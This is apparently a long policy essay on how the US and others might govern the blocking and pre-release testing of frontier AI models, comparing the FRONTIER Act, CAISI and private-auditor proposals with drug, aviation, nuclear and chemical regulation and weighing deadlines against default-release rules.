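The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft by the same two sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and reports, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits. The article mentions no power to block a model, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act's emergency power "unique". Most of the argument over the draft was about its override of state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override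 made it harmful on balance.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and had not agreed how much power the government should hold.

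| Measure | Ground for blocking | Who decides | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 letter | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; essential emerging technology | Commerce Secretary | Until further notice | Mostly exempt from ordinary judicial review |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No stated limit | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing in the department; federal court after a final order |
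| Great American AI Act draft | No blocking power reported | – | – | – |
| Senate draft, as reported | Model judged unsafe | Not reported | Not reported | Federal court |

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since the November election. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's account of the new version, which would override only less strict state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet signed on. The account includes no change to the emergency power, so the gaps in section 8 may well remain.

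Any version will have to be reintroduced, because bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends in January. By early September the House had only referred H.R. 9925 to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). With new majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats can set the agenda, but they cannot end a Senate filibuster or override a veto without Republican votes.

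### Whether statutes can keep up

The usual objection to binding officials by statute is that AI changes faster than the law. European legislators had drafted an AI Act before ChatGPT appeared and then, as CSIS recounts, scrambled to modify it. In the United States, Congress has passed nothing on blocking models in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos. A statute that lists one year's dangers may miss the next year's, and officials who find a new danger will have to ask Congress to act or stretch another law to cover it.

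Defenders of statutes reply that Congress can delegate the updating within limits, though how well this works depends on the limits. The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can veto the change within three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise the threshold. An older American proposal, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

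Allowing the threshold only to rise protects small developers from regulators who keep widening their reach, which is presumably why the sponsors chose it. But training is becoming more efficient, so the threshold may need to come down. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 in three years, a fifth of the bill's threshold. It would be just as dangerous, but section 8 would no longer cover it. The bill requires the under secretary to consider such gains when setting the threshold, but doesn't let him lower it. The European design is better here, and Congress could copy it by letting him set a lower threshold that expires after a year unless Congress confirms it.

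The technical measures in a statute go out of date much faster than the rest of it. A threshold of fifty deaths or a limit of 90 days will mean the same in 2036 as it does now. Congress can therefore define the harm, name who decides and set the time limits itself, and leave the technical measures to people who will revise them.

The export statute also lets officials decide the grounds for control. It left them to identify "emerging" technologies, and eight years later Commerce Secretary Lutnick used that provision to control a chatbot. The provision's breadth let him act three days after Fable's release, when no specialized law existed, and defenders of broad powers can fairly say that this was its purpose. But he could have acted just as fast under section 8, which allows an order without notice when there is no time to give it. That order would have had to state its basis and expire within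 45 days.

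## Independent technical bodies

Before a Commerce Secretary could use section 8 of the FRONTIER Act to block a model, somebody would have to find out what the model can do. In June, Anthropic said that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from older models, but Commerce acted as though it gave them something new. A few competent testers could probably have settled this largely factual question within days by running the same tasks on Fable and rival models, and both sides might have believed testers who had no stake in the answer.

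### What makes a body independent

Independence has at least five parts, and a body can have some without the others. Its leaders should serve fixed terms, so that nobody can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. The people it might embarrass should not control its budget. Its testers need access to the models, including versions without safeguards, and to classified evidence, because otherwise an official can answer any finding by hinting at evidence the testers have not seen. The testers should be free to publish without permission, and they need some distance from the firms whose models they test.

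An independent technical body needs expertise, freedom from industry ties, access to models and evidence, and freedom to publish, but these requirements conflict. Most people who understand frontier models well learned about them by working for a frontier developer, so a strict rule against industry ties would exclude many of the best testers. A security clearance lets a tester see classified evidence but limits what she can publish. A university laboratory is free to publish but cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model.

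### Separating the facts from the decision

The usual case for a technical body is that scientists should find out what a model can do and a politician should decide whether the risk is acceptable. The scientists are unelected, so they have no special right to decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for better software, and the politician has no special expertise in judging whether a model can write a working exploit. If the scientists publish their findings before the politician decides, he can still block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, but he has to defend that as his own choice.

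Probably no one can keep the two jobs completely apart. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts. An attacker who tries once will probably fail, but one who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^100). Whether the model "can" break in therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which depends on the sort of attacker they have in mind. They also have to decide which tools to give the model, whether to switch off its safeguards, and how long to keep looking for a better prompt when it fails. Testers who worry more about missing a dangerous model than about wrongly flagging a harmless one will make these choices differently from testers with the opposite worry.

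Testers can report results for one attempt and for a hundred, with and without safeguards, and leave officials to decide which attacker to worry about. The National Research Council took a similar view of chemicals and other health hazards in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It told agencies to keep the assessment of a risk conceptually distinct from the decision about what to do, but advised against putting them in separate organisations, since assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. For AI, this suggests that officials or legislators should choose the question in advance, such as whether a model helps an attacker more than models already on sale do, and that testers should then answer it without interference.

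### Reactors, aircraft and drugs

American nuclear regulation offers a close precedent. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission was considering a permit for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit. Its safety advisers wrote that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice out of public view. Congress responded in 1957 by making the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body that had to review every application for a power reactor. The Commission could still overrule the committee, but the committee's reports had to be public except where they contained classified material.

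The regulator also appoints the committee's members, which is a weakness. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the present regulator, to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, so the statute protected only a core of the committee's work.

Congress separated investigators from regulators more completely in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Investigators often had to ask whether the FAA had approved something it should have rejected. In 1974, Congress passed a law that moved the board out of the department, declaring that an agency doing this work must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies. The board determines the probable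 cause of a crash and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The department must reply to the recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

A similar duty to reply would suit AI testing well, because it takes officials little effort and leaves a record. But the NTSB's job is easier in one respect, because it investigates crashes that have already happened, whereas people testing an AI model before release must predict how strangers will use it. Fixed terms also protect NTSB members less than they used to. Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the statute lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. The Supreme Court has weakened such limits since 2020.

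The best measurements of how often officials follow expert advice come from drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside specialists to vote on a drug, but need not follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, found that the agency departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that it departed from 12% of votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The two studies' departure rates may differ partly because the FDA sometimes rejects a drug and approves it a few years later.

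These figures show that advice without legal force can influence decisions, but they don't show how much. The committee and the FDA's staff see the same trial data, so they would often agree even if the FDA ignored the vote. The FDA also chooses when to consult a committee. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

The FDA also chooses the questions its advisory committees vote on. In November 2020 it asked a committee whether one favourable trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, none said yes, and one was uncertain. Seven months later the FDA approved the drug on a different legal basis, because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be connected with the disease. The committee had not voted on that question, and three members resigned. An AI licensing office could likewise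 ask experts whether a model can hack into a power station, then block the model for a different reason, such as that it might help a foreign spy.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. During development, Boeing changed the software to let it move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know how much the software had changed, and agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots'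 manual.

False sensor readings activated Boeing's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Transportation Committee found in its 2020 final report that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems that the agency never learned about. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

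The employees had plenty of access and expertise but were not independent of the firm. Anyone who wants AI companies to check their own models on the government's behalf has to explain why those companies' employees would be more willing to challenge their employer. But the case doesn't discredit all delegation, because the FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became very safe. Congress kept the system in 2020, gave the FAA more control over who could act for it, and forbade manufacturers to interfere with them. The case does show that a regulator which delegates testing must keep enough experts of its own to notice when the tests are wrong.

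### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI is the nearest American equivalent for AI. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider its staff among the best technical talent in Washington.

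CAISI has little protection from the administration. No statute establishes it. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, which is what a conflict-of-interest rule would normally ask of him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It also gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. (Transformer counts $15 million, including part of a loan, and says that Britain spends nearly six times as much. Both comparisons put the British figure at roughly $80 million to $90 million.)

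Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials gave the June instruction to stop publishing assessments, intending it to last while agencies carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Testing continued internally. In a letter released on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the matter with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. There is a case for some caution, since a report ranking models by how well they hack could help a criminal choose one, but CAISI could have left out the sensitive passages. Hickok calls the halt censorship of a civilian body whose mission is to serve the public. The reports had still not resumed in November.

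CAISI does not seem to have had much influence on the year's biggest decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and that the results had little effect. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff. CAISI might have settled the factual dispute about the jailbreak, but officials did not have to consult it or consider its findings.

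In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited problems in coordinating with Commerce. By then the centre had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because moving closer to the president can give testers more influence but less independence.

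The executive order left the threshold for review to the NSA rather than CAISI. According to the text reproduced by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the agencies in charge of the process need only consult the Commerce Department. The NSA has the money, the cleared staff and the knowledge of foreign hackers that CAISI lacks. But it is part of the Defense Department and hacks foreign computers itself, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unpatched flaws and might prefer that few others have it. No public evidence suggests that this interest has affected a decision, but outsiders would have trouble telling because the threshold is classified.

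Several bills would strengthen CAISI. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a statutory basis, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of the standards agency. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the reactor committee's experience suggests that Congress should also specify which reviews the centre must carry out and which findings it must publish.

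### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has no power to block a model either, and it depends on developers to give it access.

AISI's legal position is weaker than its reputation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended making AISI an independent statutory body with operational freedom and limited political control. It warned that an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because ministers never gave it the independence they had promised. It also opposed turning AISI into a regulator, because companies might then stop trusting it. AISI is still part of a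 government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. It does well largely because ministers have funded it and let it work, which later ministers could stop doing.

The European Union's AI Act establishes a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from nobody. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert", which the Commission can investigate but need not act on. This largely separates assessing the facts from deciding what to do, and lets the experts raise questions that officials have not asked, which FDA committees mostly cannot do. However, the Commission selects the panel's members, and the arrangement is too new to have been tested much.

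### Companies in place of models

All these bodies mainly look at models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should look at the companies that build them. They compare AI with medicines and banking. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the FDA can regulate it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so bank supervisors examine the whole institution. An AI service is more like the bank, because its safety depends on how the company monitors users, guards its secrets and updates the model.

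A test of a finished model can miss risks in how the company operates. The company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. "A model" is also hard to define, because developers keep adjusting and combining models and nobody can say exactly when one becomes new. An examiner who supervises the company can require it to disclose any major gain in capability, whether or not the company calls the result a new model.

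Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They consider the objection that a company could split itself up to stay below the limit, and reply that banking and labour law already treat related companies as one and that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller firms, and admit that they have no very good answer to this. They describe possible duties for large developers, ranging from publishing information, through hiring independent safety auditors for risky decisions, to continuous inspection like that of nuclear plants, but do not choose between them.

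### Private auditors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to write standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

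Two California bills took up parts of this idea. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in suits over injury or property damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would not make developers hire auditors, but it would help the public tell genuine auditors from consultants who only claim to be auditors.

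Ball returned to the subject in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In this version, auditors would check whether a laboratory follows its published safety plan and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. Government could require certification, or reward it by protecting certified firms from some lawsuits or buying only from them. Ball thinks a government agency would do the job badly because it cannot match industry salaries, buy computing power quickly or invent new auditing methods. He also expects foreign governments to trust a private body more than an American agency. He would leave national security tests to the security agencies.

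Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the first companies such auditors would examine. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) announced on 18 June that he would start as head of its Strategic Futures team on 6 July. His plan, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), is dated 26 June and discloses both the job and his affiliation with Fathom, a group that promotes private auditors, which it calls "independent verification organisations". He had published the main idea more than a year earlier, so the job does not explain it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all expressed support for something similar, and such a system would probably suit them better than a strong public regulator.

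Ball accepts as legitimate the criticism that his auditors would mainly check companies against plans the companies wrote themselves. He answers that the leading laboratories are currently best placed to write such plans, and that auditors working inside those laboratories would learn enough to produce better standards within a few years. This is plausible for a new field, but until those standards exist, a company with an undemanding plan could pass every audit.

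*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Government would set outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Licensed private regulators would compete to turn these outcomes into technical requirements, and would lose their licences if their methods failed. Hadfield concedes that companies might capture these regulators, but thinks this is no more likely than with public regulators, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its business.

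That threat is less convincing in an industry with half a dozen large customers. If two auditors serve them all, revoking one auditor's licence would leave half the industry without an auditor, so officials may hesitate to do it. Competition can also reward leniency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

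### ARI's objection and its alternative

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that "no healthy IVO market exists today", using Fathom's abbreviation for "independent verification organisation". Ball says that the country would not be starting from nothing, because groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models. Both claims can be true. A few capable organisations exist, but a healthy market would need enough of them to examine every large developer, even after losing a bad one.

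ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would start with government examiners. The proposal covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Some examiners would test models, while others would study each company's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private auditors might one day help check whether a company follows its safety plan, but only the government would ever decide whether the plan is good enough.

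The change would come in three phases, one area of risk at a time. At first the government does all the examinations. Once officials certify that capable auditors exist, each developer faces both a government examination and one by an accredited auditor of its choice. In the last phase the developer chooses one auditor and the government assigns another. The government still does some examinations in every area so that it can check the auditors' work, which the FAA lacked the capacity to do.

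ARI would also have developers pay auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Auditors and government teams would rotate, and rules would limit moves between examiners and the companies they examine. Auditors would gradually lose any protection from lawsuits as the public came to depend on them. These measures deal with most of what went wrong with the rating agencies, though a cap on revenue from one client is hard to set when there are only six clients.

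The weak point of ARI's plan is its reliance on the government. ARI wants to build the whole system on public examiners, but CAISI, the US testing centre, has a small budget, no permanent director and an order not to publish. ARI would give the examiners dedicated funding and better pay, perhaps by using the special hiring rules of a national laboratory. It expects the government to lack examiners but not competence, while Ball expects it to lack both. CAISI's treatment in 2026 gives Ball some support, although its staff were good and the problems came from officials above them.

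Private auditors would have the same problem. In both plans the government licenses the auditors, so an administration that wanted favorable findings could approve firms likely to provide them. ARI proposes tying approval to fixed criteria, but this would help only if somebody could challenge an official who ignored them.

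## Deadlines and default release

A testing office with about $10 million a year, roughly CAISI's budget in 2026, will sooner or later still be examining a model when its developer is ready to release it. Congress can set a deadline for officials, but it also has to decide what the developer may do if they miss it. Under a default-release rule, the developer may release the model if the authority has not decided by the deadline. Congress originally chose this rule for medicines and industrial chemicals, and later abolished it for both.

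### What happens when officials are late

According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, but no law requires it to meet these targets. If the FDA is late, the company has to wait for the decision. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* describes how missed dates became common again after more than a decade when the agency was nearly always on time.

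A binding deadline is a legal duty to decide by a certain date. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by the delay can sue only if the law required the agency to act. If they win, the judge usually orders the agency to meet a new deadline. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, points out that this is a poor remedy against an agency that has just missed one. The remedy would be even worse for an AI developer, whose model might be obsolete before the judge ruled.

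If an official misses the deadline for a decision, deemed approval grants the application and deemed refusal rejects it. Deemed refusal can help the applicant a great deal by letting them go to court. For example, someone injured by a careless federal employee must ask the employee's agency for compensation before suing. If the agency has not settled the claim within six months, the claimant may treat its silence as a refusal and sue. Without that rule, the agency could keep the case out of court by never answering.

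### Clinical trials, mergers and foreign investment

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", for instance because the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the file has too little information to judge it. After a hold, the company may not start until the FDA tells it in writing that it can. The FDA can also halt a trial that is already running. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people under medical supervision, so officials who miss a problem in the first 30 days still have a fair chance of limiting the damage.

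Selling a drug exposes far more people to it than clinical trials do. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed the date. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which they do for about 2% of reported deals. The new waiting period ends 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. The companies may then merge unless the government persuades a judge to stop them. They don't get immunity, however. In 2020 the Commission sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had examined years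 earlier and let through. (A judge ruled against the Commission in 2025.)

A committee of departments led by the Treasury has 45 days to review a foreign investment, another 45 to investigate if it still has concerns, and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the whole process can take up to 120 days. These deadlines force unresolved cases up to an elected official who must answer for the result. But silence from the committee doesn't protect the buyer, because the president can later undo a deal that was never cleared. Trump tried to do this in 2020, when he ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up an app it had bought nearly three years before.

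| Activity | Normal clock | If officials stay silent | Power to act later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a clinical trial | 30 days | Company may start | FDA can halt the trial |
| Selling a new drug | 6 or 10 months (target) | Company must wait | FDA can withdraw approval |
| Large merger | 30 days, longer if agencies demand documents | Companies may merge | Agencies can sue |
| Foreign investment | Up to 120 days in stages | Buyer has no protection | President can order a sale |
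| New chemical, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Company may start | EPA can restrict the chemical |
| New chemical since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Company must wait | EPA can restrict the chemical |

### The chemicals reform of 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing, the company could begin. To intervene, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Because the company did not have to run safety tests before sending its notice, officials often needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before they could require more.

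The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. The EPA made up for the missing data partly by comparing new chemicals with similar ones it knew more about. The agency had acted to reduce risks from about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals that companies had submitted. In most cases nobody had formally found that the other 28,500 were safe, though this doesn't show that they were dangerous.

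In 2016 Congress ended entry by default and required the EPA to decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is unlikely to. The company may not start manufacturing the chemical until the EPA has made that decision and imposed any resulting restrictions. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

Reviews then became much slower. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days since 2017, and chemical companies complained of waits of more than a year. By the EPA's account, it had formally decided on only about a fifth of new chemicals before the reform, so the new law required about five times as many findings, and the agency's staff did not grow in proportion. The refund does little to help companies, because the fee is a few tens of thousands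 of dollars and a year's delay costs them far more.

Defenders of the reform can answer that reviews were faster before partly because regulators didn't have to reach a conclusion. Many industrial chemicals also persist in soil and water, so the effects of a mistake can outlast the company that made the chemical. These are good reasons for requiring a finding. But a new chemical may be a safer substitute for one already on sale, and then every month of delay leaves people exposed to the older product. Nobody has a good count of the harm caused by mistaken releases or by delays.

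EPA reviewers still faced pressure to hurry after default entry ended. In 2021 several EPA scientists accused managers of pushing them to play down hazards so that reviews would finish sooner, and the agency's inspector general later found that supervisors had retaliated against some of the scientists. An AI licensing law that required a positive finding for every model would probably create the same problem unless Congress paid for enough testers beforehand.

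### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can also make decisions worse. The best-known evidence is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees for reviewing their products, and the agency accepted target dates in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

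Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared the safety records of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its target date with those of drugs it approved at other times. In the original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. These problems included withdrawals from the market and "black box" warnings, the most severe kind on an American drug label.

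The FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date. Carpenter published corrections in July. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the new figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005.

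These percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs. If a further check cleared four of the 13 and found problems with four more drugs in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, and the difference could easily be chance. The argument over a handful of warnings therefore mattered a great deal.

Carpenter, with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues, returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They found that decisions pile up just before the target dates and that drugs approved then have more safety problems afterwards. They suspect that officials skimp on the last steps, such as writing the label and planning how doctors will manage the risks. They also allow that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get drugs sooner. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data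 still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the dataset and accounting for more of those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

Officials may rush even if nobody sets a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these periods have more serious side effects. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). In a Cato Institute brief with the same title as their 2021 paper, Cohen, Gurun and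 Li suggest spreading approvals more evenly through the year, or holding some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review. Both ideas would be easy to apply to the licensing of AI models.

The drug studies suggest that hurried officials make more mistakes, though the 2008 numbers are too fragile to show how many more. They don't test default release. An FDA official who ran out of time could miss the date, and the drug stayed off the market. Under default release, the product would go on sale unless the official found a reason to object in time, so the pressure would be considerably stronger. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, advised "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

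### Default release for AI models

Trump's June order mentions up to 30 days of government access but does not specify what happens when they end. De Mooy observes that during the GPT-5.6 delay, nobody outside could tell when the review period had started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. She proposes a maximum review period, after which the model would be released by default unless officials named the law that allowed them to hold it longer.

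She would also limit officials to a closed set of outcomes. They could let the model proceed, with or without conditions, permit a limited release, delay release for a bounded time while they gathered evidence, or restrict the model under an identified legal authority. The closed list would prevent the vague, indefinite requests that developers complained about in 2026. However, officials could use the bounded delay to avoid default release, because an official who is merely behind schedule can always ask for more evidence. The rule would need to limit how many such delays one model can face.

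OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June order, proposes that the most capable models undergo mandatory CAISI tests before public release, once CAISI has enough experts and equipment. Congress would set the time limit by statute. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model "without penalty". CAISI would recommend safeguards but could never block a model. The developer would decide what to do and publish both the findings and its response.

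OpenAI's default release rule sacrifices less safety than it might seem to, because even a completed test with alarming results would not stop the release. But the findings would be unavailable until after the release at the earliest, and the plan relies on published findings to discipline developers. OpenAI and any company with a similar release schedule would also benefit considerably from a predictable date.

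The main criticism comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the plan, Khan (2026) writes that the testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI can finish three evaluations a month and five developers each submit a model in the same month, two models would be released without a completed test. A developer worried about its model's results could deliberately submit in a busy month.

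Khan concedes that it is legitimate to want to keep a single government censor from blocking a company's release. But she objects that under this plan permission is automatic if the regulator is too overworked to act in time, when precaution would suggest withholding it. Liability and disclosure don't undo a catastrophe. The $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act might not solve the problem either, because the scarce resources are classified computing facilities and experts, whom industry pays more. She suggests either guaranteeing enough money for the tests or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

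Congress has tried a time-limited extension for guns. A licensed dealer may generally complete a sale if the FBI has not finished a background check within three business days. In April 2015 Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way because an examiner had not found the record that should have disqualified him, and in June he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. In 2022 Congress gave the FBI up to ten business days for buyers under 21 whose records need a closer look. (Roof had just turned 21, so the change would not have covered him.) Most buyers still get an answer quickly, and officials get extra time only if they have found something to investigate. An AI law could likewise allow one extension if the testers state which dangerous result they are trying to confirm. An extension would not help if CAISI had too few staff to begin the test, which is the case that worries Khan most.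 Congress would then have to allow the release of untested models, make developers wait, or pay for more testers.

### What a month's delay costs

The economic case for default release is that frontier models lose their value quickly. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in June that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Ball added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies the government might allow to use a model.

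The argument is strongest when only one company has to wait. If every developer waits 30 days, each model is released a month later but is also superseded a month later, so it can lead the market for about as long. Developers would still lose money, because they borrow to train models and must pay interest while they wait. Foreign rivals outside the system would also gain a month. But an equal, predictable delay costs a company much less than Ball suggests, whereas an unequal delay shifts part of one company's revenue to another. Small developers with little cash are the most exposed, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argues that mandatory review favours large, well-funded companies anyway.

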